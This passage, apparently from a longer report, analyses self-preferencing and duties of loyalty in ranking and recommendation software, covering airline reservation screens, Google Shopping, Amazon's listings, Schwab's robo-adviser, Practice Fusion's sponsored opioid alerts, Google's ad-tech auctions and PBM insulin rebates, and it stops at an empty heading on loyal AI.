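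The increase is consistent with the September findings. A center that charged rivals $3,000 for a colonoscopy before the purchase and 11 percent more afterward would charge $3,330, still less than the $3,502 rivals paid elsewhere in 2023. The September study also excludes doctors' fees, which caused most of the increase.

The evidence of an increase is much weaker for ordinary doctors' visits. *The Impact of Health Insurer Acquisitions of Physician Practices on Prices* examines the prices rival insurers paid to 12 practices that Optum bought between 2015 and 2019. Prices at most of them did not change significantly compared with similar practices. Prices for established patients' visits rose by 4.5 percent at the largest practice. Before the purchases, prices were rising faster at the acquired practices than at the comparison practices, so some of that increase might have happened anyway.

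The Cornell researchers also checked whether doctors changed their referrals after joining Optum and found no significant shift overall. The practices Optum bought already preferred surgery centers. Before the purchase, they sent 81.3 percent of patients to a surgery center instead of a hospital outpatient department, compared with 69.8 percent at other practices. An auditor who looked only at records from after the purchase could easily attribute that earlier gap to ownership. Healthcare Dive does mention some evidence of extra referrals to Optum's own centers in markets where the company had a large presence.

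### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement may come from the type of service, because insurers rank differently on doctors' fees than on facility fees. In Arnold and Fulton's data on doctors, Aetna paid the least, at $86 for a moderately complex office visit, compared with UnitedHealthcare's $139. But Aetna is among the highest payers of facility fees in *Commercial Price Variation for Common Services in General Surgery*, which covers 5,298 facilities. UnitedHealthcare also ranks high there, so the low fees it pays surgery centers may not extend to other facilities.

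Bargaining explains only part of the difference. UnitedHealthcare may pay outside centers less than its rivals do because it is larger, but that advantage mostly disappeared in markets with few insurers or few providers. A center with little competition can resist a large insurer, and in some of these markets the rivals may also be large. Inside the group, the insurer and the center may not really bargain, and the parent can choose whichever price suits it.

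Regulation gives the parent a reason to set high internal prices in some plans but not in others. Kakani and colleagues' study of Medicare's drug plans is still the best evidence for this. A high loss ratio alone is weak evidence of inflated internal prices. *Hospital–Medicare Advantage vertical integration and medical loss ratios* finds higher ratios at insurers with hospital owners, but those insurers also had lower claims and premiums. Their markets, benefits or members may account for the difference.

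Where Optum's surgery centers are cheaper to run, a low internal price may be close to what an unrelated insurer could have negotiated. The FTC could estimate what pharmacies paid for a pill, but none of the studies of doctors or surgery centers measured what the care cost to provide. They can show that two insurers pay different prices, but not which price is closer to cost.

These payment gaps are evidence of incentives, but none of the studies examined a routing or approval model, so they can't show what objective one was given. The prices do show why that objective would be hard to infer from a model's recommendations. At the average colonoscopy prices, a model that minimized the insurer's bill would choose Optum's center, at $1,690, over one charging $2,618. A model that maximized the owner's profit would probably choose it too, since the facility fee would stay in the group. When choosing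 between doctors, the two models could make different choices if an Optum practice charged a markup, as they did for the clinic visit in the previous section.

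## Self-preferencing: when favoring one's own product is a distortion

A firm's own option at the top of a list is weak evidence of favoritism, because it may be the cheapest, as Optum's surgery centers were for colonoscopies. Regulators have faced the same problem with airlines, search engines and online stores, where outsiders can see much more of the ranking than they can in health care.

### The definition and three look-alikes

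Self-preferencing means treating one's own product better than a rival's when its merits to the customer don't explain the difference. If the product would rank lower under a different owner, with customers getting the same quality, price and service, the company is favoring it because of who owns it.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, uses a similar idea. It bars them from ranking their own products "more favourably" than "similar services or products of a third party". The word "similar" is important. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024) point out in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* that a platform's own product may rank higher because it is cheaper or better.

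Suppose an insurer's app lists its parent company's mail pharmacy above an independent one. Here are four possible reasons.

| Why the owned pharmacy comes first | Its rank under another owner, with the same deal for members | Self-preferencing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It delivers two days sooner | First | No |
| Members like its brand and ask for it | First | No |
| It shares a warehouse with a sister company and charges members $5 less | First | No |
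| It shares a warehouse, the owner keeps the $5, and the app counts that $5 in the ranking | Second | Yes |

The third row shows why the imagined change of owner must keep the price the same. If the parent actually sold the pharmacy, the pharmacy would lose the shared warehouse, its price might rise, and it might drop to second place. That wouldn't make the earlier ranking unfair, because members were getting a lower price.

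Members' liking for a brand is harder to judge. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* that people's preferences can change with the design of the site where they make their choices. If a company has listed its own brand first for years, customers may trust the brand because they have bought it so often. A ranking that follows their current preferences would then preserve the effects of earlier favoritism.

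Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) judge a ranking by its outcomes and call it biased if they fall below the frontier, the set of outcomes that maximize a weighted sum of consumers' gains and sellers' profits. A platform can choose how much weight to give sellers as a group relative to consumers. But if it gives its own profit more weight than another seller's, it will usually leave consumers or sellers worse off than some other ranking would. Applying this definition requires data on how rank affects sales, which platforms rarely share.

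### Airline reservation screens

American Airlines and United began putting their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies in 1976. An agent typed a route and a time, and the screen listed flights from many airlines. In 1982 American found that agents booked the first flight listed more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92 percent of the time.

The systems ordered flights by factors such as departure time, total travel time and connections. The owners could favor their own flights by changing how much each factor counted or by penalizing other airlines' flights. In this invented example, a traveler asks to leave at 9:00, and the flight with the lowest score appears first in the list.

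| Flight | Minutes from requested time | Travel time in minutes | Score | Score with a 60-minute penalty for other airlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another airline, 9:10 | 10 | 120 | 130 | 190 |
| The system's owner, 9:45 | 45 | 125 | 170 | 170 |

The penalty puts an implicit weight in writing. It means the owner would rather sell its own ticket than save the traveler up to an hour. The traveler usually didn't see the screen and had to rely on the agent.

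In late 1981 New York Air, a low-fare airline, started flying from LaGuardia to Detroit in competition with American. Its flights soon moved to the bottom of Sabre's screen, bookings dried up, and it went from eight Detroit flights a day to none. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display of American's flights was the competitive reason for creating the system.

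The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the practice in rules that took effect in November 1984. Airline-owned systems could no longer use an airline's identity to rank flights, and they had to charge all airlines the same fees.

The rules didn't remove every advantage. A system could still list a connection on one airline above a connection between two airlines. Many travelers prefer to stay with one airline, which is then responsible if they miss the second flight. But this ranking also helped airlines with large hubs, including the systems' owners. A ranking criterion can favor the owner without referring to ownership, and it is then hard to tell whether the owner chose it for that reason.

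### Google Shopping

Google could argue more plausibly that its own results were better. Its shopping service, like independent sites such as Idealo, compares prices from different stores. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own service in search results.

Google's ordinary ranking algorithms pushed down comparison sites, partly because such sites tend to repeat content from elsewhere. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. Google's own service wasn't subject to those algorithms, and its results appeared with pictures and prices in a box at or near the top of the first page.

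Position mattered about as much as it had for airlines. The Commission found that the ten ordinary results on the first page got about 95 percent of clicks, while the first result on the second page got about 1 percent.

Google said that it was improving its search results and that shoppers liked the box. Both claims may be true, and they would explain why Google built the box, but not why rivals couldn't appear there on the same terms. In 2021 the EU's General Court observed that rival services could never get the same treatment, even if their results were more relevant. The court could therefore see that ownership mattered without estimating how good each service was.

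The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal on September 10, 2024. It held that a dominant company doesn't break competition law merely by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Google's conduct was unlawful because it combined the two practices in a market where rivals depended on Google for traffic they couldn't easily replace. The court also held that the Commission doesn't always have to reconstruct what would have happened without the conduct, and can prove the conduct's effects in other ways.

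After the 2017 decision, Google opened its shopping box to rivals through an auction and had its own shopping unit bid for places too. This doesn't necessarily put the unit on equal terms with rivals, because its payments only move money from one part of Google to another. Its bid is a transfer price, which restrains the unit only if Google actually makes it cover its costs from its own revenue.

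The case also led to claims for damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo and €107 million to Producto, another comparison company. Google said it would appeal.

The Commission has since turned to the DMA, which is stricter than competition law. Under competition law, Dash and colleagues explain, regulators weigh the good and bad effects of self-preferencing case by case, but a platform can't defend it under the DMA by showing that the benefits outweigh the harm. In March 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google's parent, Alphabet, was breaking the DMA by favoring its own shopping, hotel, transport and other services in search results.

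### Amazon's featured offer

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon may be one of them. An algorithm picks one seller for the "featured offer", the box with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. This box accounts for more than 80 percent of sales. Amazon tells sellers that price, shipping, customer service and having the item in stock improve their chances of winning it, but it doesn't publish the formula.

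The products in this contest are identical, so quality can't explain who wins. Dash and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 contests in the United States, India, Germany and France. In India, where Amazon can't sell directly, they counted sellers it part-owned as Amazon. Amazon won over 80 percent of the contests it entered. At least one rival had a lower price in a quarter of Amazon's wins in the United States and India, 14 percent in Germany and 12 percent in France.

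Shoppers may pay more for a seller they trust or for faster delivery, so a higher price doesn't prove favoritism. To test this, the researchers showed 200 people the four cheapest offers for products that Amazon had won without the lowest price. Participants chose Amazon's offer 31 percent of the time, while the algorithm had picked Amazon in over 80 percent of its selections for those products. The share of participants' choices that went to Amazon ranged from 20 percent in Germany to 54 percent in India.

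This is decent evidence that the algorithm didn't simply follow shoppers' preferences, but the size of the gap is misleading. The researchers chose the products because Amazon had won them, so the algorithm's figure was likely to be high. Participants also weren't spending their own money.

The audit found a clearer distortion in the sellers' ratings. When Amazon handles delivery for a seller, it may cross out a customer's complaint about delivery and leave it out of the seller's score, which it doesn't do for sellers that ship their own orders. Amazon had crossed out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for sellers that used its warehouses. These sellers had the best ratings without those reviews, but in India, the United States and Germany they fell below sellers that shipped their own orders once the reviews were counted. The shopper still gets the late package, though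 it may be fair not to blame the seller for Amazon's delivery. An algorithm that ranked sellers by these scores would favor those that use Amazon's warehouses, even if it ignored ownership.

In December 2022 the European Commission closed two investigations into Amazon after the company agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer and to show a second offer if it differed enough in price or delivery. Amazon also agreed not to use other sellers' private data to compete with them. The audit's data predate these commitments, so the German and French figures may no longer hold.

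### Three ways to measure bias in Amazon's listings

Amazon also ranks different products against each other, including those from its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. In September 2023, the FTC and 17 states sued the company, alleging among other things that it biased search results to favor its own products over ones it knew to be better.

The usual way to test such a claim is to compare products that look equally good. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, asked 184 frequent Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension, which recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. They then estimated how many places higher a product ranked if it was an Amazon brand, and how many if it was a paid advertisement.

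| Comparison | Amazon brand | Paid advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products in the same search | 6.2 places higher | 7.1 places higher |
| Same, after adjusting for price, ratings, delivery and relevance | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Same, only searches that showed an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 |

More than a third of the raw advantage disappears after the adjustment, because Amazon's brands tend to be cheaper and have many more reviews. The remaining advantage is 30 to 60 percent of what an advertiser gets by paying. Other well-known brands had no significant advantage, so brand recognition alone doesn't seem to explain it. But the data didn't include how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and those rates might justify the higher rank.

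Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a much larger gap of 24 places, using more than 8 million listings from 22 of Amazon's national sites, with longer lists of results and fewer adjustments. More usefully, he found that the advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from about 30 places to 20 about two months after the EU designated Amazon as a "gatekeeper" under the DMA in September 2023, while other major brands' ranks didn't change.

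Amazon probably changed something, because shoppers don't lose interest in a brand on 22 sites at once. Most of the fall came from a change in which Amazon products appeared at all, and only about two places came from the same products moving down. The fall doesn't prove that the earlier ranking was biased, since Amazon may have become overcautious. The EU may not have been the cause either, because the FTC sued Amazon in the same month and the change also appeared outside Europe. Amazon said in its March 2024 compliance report that its ranking models don't distinguish between its own products and others'.

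Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no bias in favor of Amazon. They measured how visible each product was across about a million daily searches in Germany, France and Britain from May 2020 to January 2021, excluding advertisements. They gave more weight to popular searches and to positions that shoppers are likely to click.

The first test followed the same product over time and checked whether it became more visible on days when Amazon held the featured offer. The increase was statistically significant in only one of eight samples, French best-sellers, where it was 4.9 percent. With eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a one in three chance of at least one such result by luck. For best-sellers in all three countries combined, the estimate was 1.6 percent, with a range of roughly −4 to +8 percent, which rules out a large effect. A large effect is still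 possible in the German battery sample, where the estimate was 24 percent, with a plausible range of −11 to +73 percent.

The second test compared 749 Amazon Basics products with similar house brands from other sellers. After adjusting for sales, price, reviews and other features, Amazon's products were 46 to 50 percent less visible, compared with an unadjusted gap of about 10 percent. Amazon's products sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so the model predicted a much higher rank than they received.

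This adjustment could hide favoritism. If Amazon had promoted one of its own products in the past, that product would have gained sales and reviews, and the test would treat its high rank as deserved. Farronato and colleagues' adjustment for reviews has the same weakness. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also tried an outcome-based test, which compares how well products sell at a given level of visibility. If Amazon's products needed more visibility than others to reach the same sales, that would suggest Amazon was promoting them too much. This test found no favoritism either.

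The favoritism may be in the advertisements. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's data, Amazon Basics products had 2.9 times the sponsored visibility of comparable products. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, found an even larger difference on Amazon's Indian site. They collected both sponsored recommendations and "organic" ones, which are based on what other customers had viewed, from the pages of about 10,800 backpacks and 5,400 batteries. The table shows how many other products' pages recommended the average item.

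| Product | Organic | Sponsored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

Amazon's brands made up only 0.3 percent of the batteries, so that average covers fewer than 20 products. Even so, the researchers estimated that a shopper who browsed by following sponsored recommendations would spend nearly a quarter of the time on Amazon's batteries.

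Advertisements favor whoever pays for them, so whether Amazon's ads for its own products are self-preferencing depends on what Amazon pays. When Amazon fills a slot with its own product, it gives up the fee that another advertiser would have paid, as it told Congress in 2019. If its retail business bears that full cost, it is competing like any other advertiser, but if it gets the slot for less, the discount is a form of self-preferencing that outsiders can't see. Even the market price may be unreliable. The FTC and 22 states have accused Amazon in a separate suit of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

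The FTC's main case against Amazon is scheduled for trial in Seattle on March 29, 2027, before a judge without a jury (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). That date could slip, because a California judge has called the January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, an Action Network campaign page against Amazon, says the company asked the judge on October 16, 2026 to dismiss part of the FTC's case. The FTC also accuses Amazon of penalizing sellers that charge less elsewhere, so a ruling might not settle whether Amazon's search results are biased.

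### Can favoring the house brand help customers?

Supermarkets give their own brands good shelf space, and few people object. *History Shows How Private Labels and Self-Preferencing Help Consumers* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that limiting the practice would protect producers at consumers' expense. House brands can push down other brands' prices. A company that can promote its own products also has more reason to invest in them and in the store where it sells them.

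The best evidence for this view is an experiment in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025). The researchers recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in 2023 and used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some of them. Those shoppers found products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, and didn't spend more time searching. The researchers then used everyone's choices to model how much shoppers valued different products.

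| Simulated change | Effect on shoppers' gains |
| --- | --- |
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.5% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.2% |
| Move Amazon's brands down four places | −0.33% |

In one study, Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than products that looked equally good. Closing the gap didn't help shoppers on average, because some shoppers particularly like Amazon's brands and want to find them quickly. One of the researchers, Fradkin, joined Amazon after they finished the study.

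These results support Amazon's right to sell its own brands much more than its right to favor them. Most of the 5.5 percent comes from the products being available, and they would stay on sale under a ban on self-preferencing. Shoppers gained an average of $3.22 per search, so moving Amazon's brands down would cost them about one cent. The researchers found that shoppers' liking for Amazon's brands explained only about half of the four places. The other two places may well be self-preferencing, but it apparently did shoppers almost no harm.

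The simulations let prices change but keep the range of products fixed. If rivals stopped developing new products because they expected Amazon's to rank higher, shoppers could lose more over several years than they gained at first. The figures for shoppers' gains also exclude other sellers' lost profits. The researchers mention the short time frame and that they studied products with plenty of substitutes, such as batteries and paper towels.

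The airline case is one reply to the investment argument. American had spent heavily on Sabre and wanted a return. After 1984 it could still charge other airlines for bookings, as long as it charged them all the same fee. Such a fee can pay for a system without misleading its users, though it raises rivals' costs.

### Referral and pharmacy tools

Health insurers' tools are more like the airline screens than Amazon, because a clinic's referral coordinator or an insurer's call-center worker may see the full list and give the patient only one name. If staff usually take the first option, as travel agents did, a small change in the ranking could redirect many patients. The default pharmacy in a member's app works like Amazon's featured offer, because most people will probably accept it. As with airline connections, a neutral-sounding criterion such as "shares records with your doctor" may help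 patients and still favor clinics the insurer's parent owns.

A company could defend such a tool with any of the three look-alikes. For example, shared records might spare the patient a repeated test. An auditor would have to check that the tool gave the same credit to an outside clinic that shared its records. With access to the tool, the auditor could also run an ownership-swap test, changing only the clinic's owner to see whether the ranking changed.

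Even a tool that passed could serve patients badly. Suppose it sends them to an Optum surgery center because the insurer pays less there, although their copay is the same everywhere and the wait is a month longer. The tool is putting the insurer's savings ahead of the patients' time, but it isn't self-preferencing if it would also send them to an outside center with the same price and wait.

The reassuring results from Amazon don't apply to patients. Half of the searches in Farronato and colleagues' model had 57 or more products, with prices and reviews. A patient may get one referral, with no price and little information about quality, and the insurer may not cover the alternatives. Moving a product down four places has little effect on a shopper who can keep scrolling, but a clinic moved from first to second place may lose nearly every patient if the tool shows only one clinic.

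This also makes the bias harder to measure. Researchers could study Amazon because anyone can search it, whereas an insurer's referral list may be visible only to staff or to members who log in. A clinic that the tool never shows has no rank to compare. The outcome-based test is difficult too, because sales are evidence of what customers want only if customers can choose. If nearly all patients go where the tool sends them, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that it sent them to the right place. Researchers would need to compare how patients fared at each clinic, adjusting for how sick they were on arrival.

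## Acting for a client: duties of loyalty and algorithms that breached them

Few shoppers expect a store to recommend a rival's batteries. A seller can usually favor its own goods as long as it doesn't mislead anyone or break competition law. An agent, whom a client relies on to choose or act for them, has less freedom.

A fiduciary duty is the strictest obligation an agent can owe a client. It requires the agent to put the client's interests ahead of its own and to take proper care. Lawyers, trustees and investment advisers owe this duty. They can still charge a fee, and they can often keep a conflict of interest if the client understands it and agrees.

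A fully loyal agent gives zero weight to its own gain when it chooses among options for the client. This standard is broader than a ban on self-preferencing. For example, an app might recommend whichever pharmacy pays it the largest commission and treat its owner's pharmacy like any other. The app isn't self-preferencing, but it is disloyal to a patient who thinks it is looking for the best deal.

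### Who owes loyalty in an employer health plan

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law, governs most health plans that private employers offer. It requires a plan's fiduciaries to act solely in the interest of the workers and family members in the plan, and to pay only reasonable expenses. The employer, or a committee it appoints, is usually a fiduciary and must carefully choose and supervise the insurer and the PBM. But the law treats an employer's decision about what benefits the plan will offer as a business decision, so fiduciary duties don't apply to it.

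Other companies become fiduciaries through what they do. ERISA imposes the duty on anyone who has discretion over how a plan runs, or control over its assets, but only for that part of their work. An insurer that decides claims is therefore usually a fiduciary, even if it pays those claims from its own money. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh when they review a denial. The conflict counts for less if the insurer separates its claims staff from its finance staff, or penalizes wrong decisions regardless of whom they benefit. An insurer could apply the second safeguard to an approval model by counting both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals as errors.

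PBMs have usually argued that they aren't fiduciaries. They say their contracts with employers already fix drug prices and the division of rebates, so they only carry out agreed terms. They also say they negotiate with manufacturers for their own business, and that an employer is free to reject their standard drug list. In 2007 a federal appeals court accepted much of this reasoning in a lawsuit by a Chicago carpenters' benefit fund against Caremark.

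The argument is convincing for a price written into the contract, but weaker for choices the contract leaves open, such as which pharmacy to suggest to a particular patient. A PBM that hands those choices to software still has discretion over them, so automation alone shouldn't free it from fiduciary duty. Lawmakers can also require PBMs to disclose their income or pass on rebates without making them fiduciaries.

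One parent company can therefore own an insurer that owes a duty of loyalty when it decides a claim, a PBM that denies owing one, and a clinic that sells care. All three might use the same model.

### Schwab's cash holdings

Investment advisers clearly owe a fiduciary duty, and one of the best-documented cases of software with a conflict of interest comes from their industry. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser, a service that chooses and manages investments automatically. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab* (2022) reports that the service charged no advisory fee, unlike most of its competitors, but required clients to hold pre-set amounts of cash. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that the portfolios held between 6 and 29.4 percent of clients' money in cash from March 2015 to November 2018.

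That cash went to a bank in the same group. The bank lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, found that Schwab had set the amount for business reasons and to make up for the fee it did not charge, as Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the company's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, clients would earn less for the same risk because of the cash.

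A free service can cost a client more than a paid one. Suppose a client has $100,000, including $12,000 in cash. The bank pays 0.2 percent on the cash and lends it at 2.2 percent, so it makes $240 a year. If a portfolio with less cash and the same risk would have earned the client $400 more, the client would do better to pay a disclosed advisory fee of 0.25 percent, or $250, and keep the other $150.

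If managers of such a service fix the cash level before the software chooses the other investments, the owner's interest constrains what the software can choose. The software could still be excellent at choosing those investments, so an auditor who tested only how well it picks stocks and bonds would miss the constraint.

In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million of this was forfeited profit and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. Neither figure measures what clients lost, which could be more or less than what Schwab gained. Clients could see how much cash they held, but not the analyses that suggested this was a bad deal. The SEC could see those analyses, and it credits its routine examiners as well as its investigators.

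The SEC faulted Schwab for not telling clients about the conflict, but it didn't prohibit robo-advisers from holding cash at an affiliated bank. A company can therefore comply by disclosing an arrangement that still costs clients money. How much the disclosure helps clients depends on whether they read and understand it.

### A drug maker's alert in the doctor's software

Software can also serve the interests of an outside company that pays for influence. Practice Fusion sold electronic health record software, which doctors use to keep patients' charts. The software displayed alerts during appointments, and doctors would reasonably take these alerts for neutral medical advice.

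Practice Fusion admitted to soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid company, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promoted the alert to the opioid company as a good return on its investment. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

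The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had 13 similar arrangements with drug makers, and the company settled without any finding of liability. Drug makers allegedly helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, and sometimes drafted its wording. Each of these can make a system favor a drug maker's interests without changing a predictive model. If a guideline recommends a drug for severe pain but moderate pain triggers the alert, the alert can quote the guideline accurately and still appear for the wrong patients.

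Patients were the most likely to be harmed, but no one has published a count of those who received opioids they didn't need. The Department of Justice says only that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019. The $145 million settlement is a poor measure of how many patients did, because it also covered claims that Practice Fusion had lied about its software's technical features to get it certified. Under the agreement, an independent organization must approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it, and Practice Fusion must publish documents about its conduct.

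Prosecutors could trace a payment from one company to another. A company that owned both the records software and the drug could change what triggered the alerts without paying anyone, and investigators would have to find the motive in internal messages or in the alerts themselves.

### Google on both sides of the auction

Google worked for both buyers and sellers of online advertising. When someone opens a web page, a split-second auction often decides which advertisement appears. Google's AdWords, now Google Ads, bid on behalf of advertisers. Its ad server, DFP, managed the auction for publishers such as news sites. Its exchange, AdX, connected the two and typically kept about 20 percent of the price. Advertisers want a low price, publishers want a high one, and the exchange earns money only on sales that pass through it.

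In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. She dismissed a claim about tools for advertisers. Google disagreed with the ruling on its publisher tools and said that publishers choose them because they are "simple, affordable and effective", according to AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly* (2025). Brinkema applied competition law, as the EU had in the Google Shopping case, and didn't hold that Google was anyone's fiduciary, but some of the practices she condemned are easiest to understand as disloyalty.

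One was "Last Look", which let AdX see the best competing price before it bid. Suppose a rival exchange offers a publisher $2.00 for a space, and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00. Without knowing the rival's offer, AdX might bid $2.60. With Last Look, it can win at $2.01. The publisher loses 59 cents because the ad server it relied on to sell the space showed AdX the rival's offer. The advertiser saves the 59 cents, and AdX collects its fee on a sale it could have lost. Google's software therefore helped one client at another's expense, in a way that also brought business to Google's exchange.

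Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, argues that such policies overcharged publishers and took away their control over prices, and reads the judge's opinion as suggesting that publishers suffered most. Their total losses are unknown, and the Justice Department and 17 states didn't seek restitution for them. The federal government had claimed damages for its own advertising, and Google ended that claim by paying $2.29 million, which was the full amount tripled, with interest. The exchange PubMatic (2025) has since sued Google, alleging that Google's conduct raised advertisers' costs and cut publishers' revenue. The government's case took about a year of document requests and expert analysis before trial, which gave it far more access than a publisher would have had.

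On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to break up the business. The plaintiffs had wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winner inside DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if necessary. She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya explains that she thought a sale would be too complex, noted that the plaintiffs had no committed buyer, and took into account that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

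She ordered changes in Google's conduct instead. AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, free software that lets publishers collect bids from many exchanges. AdWords may favor Google's own exchange and ad server only when doing so meets the advertiser's return-on-investment goals. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google offered this last commitment after the trial. It comes close to a duty of loyalty because it lets Google favor its own exchange only to serve the client's goals.

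The details are not final. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, describes a draft judgment that the two sides filed on October 2 with their competing wordings. The judge hadn't signed it as of October 6. The government wanted rivals to have access to the exchange within six months, and Google wanted twelve, or up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. They also disagreed about the powers of the monitor who will check compliance. The rules will last six years, not the 15 that the plaintiffs requested. The government may still appeal the refusal to break up Google, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

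The government's best argument for a breakup, made in the Department of Justice's brief, was that conduct rules would require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives" while the court supervised it indefinitely. Google replied in its own brief that the plaintiffs' lead economist had conceded under the judge's questioning that well-made and enforced rules would make divestiture unnecessary. Both points can be right, because the concession depends on enforcement, which Google's incentives make harder. Montoya notes that when Google dropped a policy that its customers disliked, it repeatedly found another that gave it an advantage. A monitor who checks only for the old practices could therefore miss new ones.

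### Insulin and the drug list

A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) is in a similar position because it negotiates rebates from drug manufacturers for health plans and can keep part of the money. If the rebate is a percentage of the list price, the PBM can earn more from a more expensive version of the same drug.

In this invented example, a manufacturer sells identical insulin under two labels. One has a list price of $300 and a $210 rebate. The PBM keeps $21 of the rebate and passes $189 to the employer. The other label costs $100 and has no rebate. The table shows what each party gains or loses if the PBM lists only the $300 version, and it leaves out the pharmacy's margin.

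| Party | Patient pays the full list price until meeting a deductible | Patient pays a flat $30 copay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PBM | +$21 | +$21 |
| Employer | +$189 | −$11 |
| Patient | −$200 | $0 |
| Manufacturer | −$10 | −$10 |

The PBM gains either way. The employer loses a little on patients with a copay but gains much more on those still paying a deductible, so it saves money overall if patients paying a deductible fill more than 5.5 percent of the prescriptions. It may use the savings to lower everyone's premiums, in which case patients who need insulin subsidize colleagues who don't. A PBM perfectly loyal to the employer's budget could therefore choose the same list as one that cared only about its rebate.

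The FTC made allegations of this kind in September 2024, in a case before its own administrative court against Caremark, Express Scripts, Optum Rx and their affiliated rebate negotiators. It alleged that the PBMs' demand for large rebates pushed up list prices, and that they excluded cheaper versions of insulin even when those were identical to the expensive ones. The list price of one insulin, Humalog, rose from $21 in 1999 to more than $274 in 2017. The PBMs denied wrongdoing, saying that manufacturers set list prices, that rebates reduce what plans pay, and that they had programs to limit patients' costs.

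Express Scripts settled in February 2026, agreeing to stop preferring a high-priced version of a drug over an identical low-priced one on its standard lists. It also agreed to offer employers a standard arrangement in which patients' payments depend on the price after rebates and its own income from manufacturers doesn't depend on list prices. This settlement covers future conduct and doesn't establish that the allegations were true. It also left the claims against Caremark and Optum Rx unresolved.

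The terms change the PBM's incentive, which should make them easier to enforce than an order to be fair. Under the standard arrangement, the $300 insulin would no longer score higher in a model that ranked drugs by the PBM's income. But an employer that preferred large rebates might still ask for another arrangement, and the patient in the first column would then still pay $300.

### The SEC's rule for conflicted software

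In July 2023, a year after the Schwab settlement, the SEC proposed a rule to address such conflicts before they caused losses. It covered brokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict or guide investors' behavior. The rule would have required them to check, including by testing, whether a tool used to interact with investors took the firm's interests into account. If the tool put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough.

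Under that rule, Schwab couldn't have relied on a sentence in a brochure, and might have had to show that the cash level was no worse for clients than one chosen without considering the bank's income.

Critics objected most to the proposal's breadth. It defined the technology so loosely that a spreadsheet could qualify, and almost any tool a business uses takes some account of the business's interests. Brokers and advisers warned that they might abandon useful software because they couldn't prove they had dealt with every conflict. Opponents argued that existing duties applied to algorithms and that investors could judge a conflict for themselves once they knew about it. Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal.

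The Schwab case only partly supports the objection about existing duties. The old rules did apply to a robo-adviser, but the settlement came three and a half years after the period it covered. The objection about breadth is stronger, though a narrower rule could have addressed it, such as one covering only tools that recommend products or set a portfolio's contents. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

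### Proposals for loyal AI

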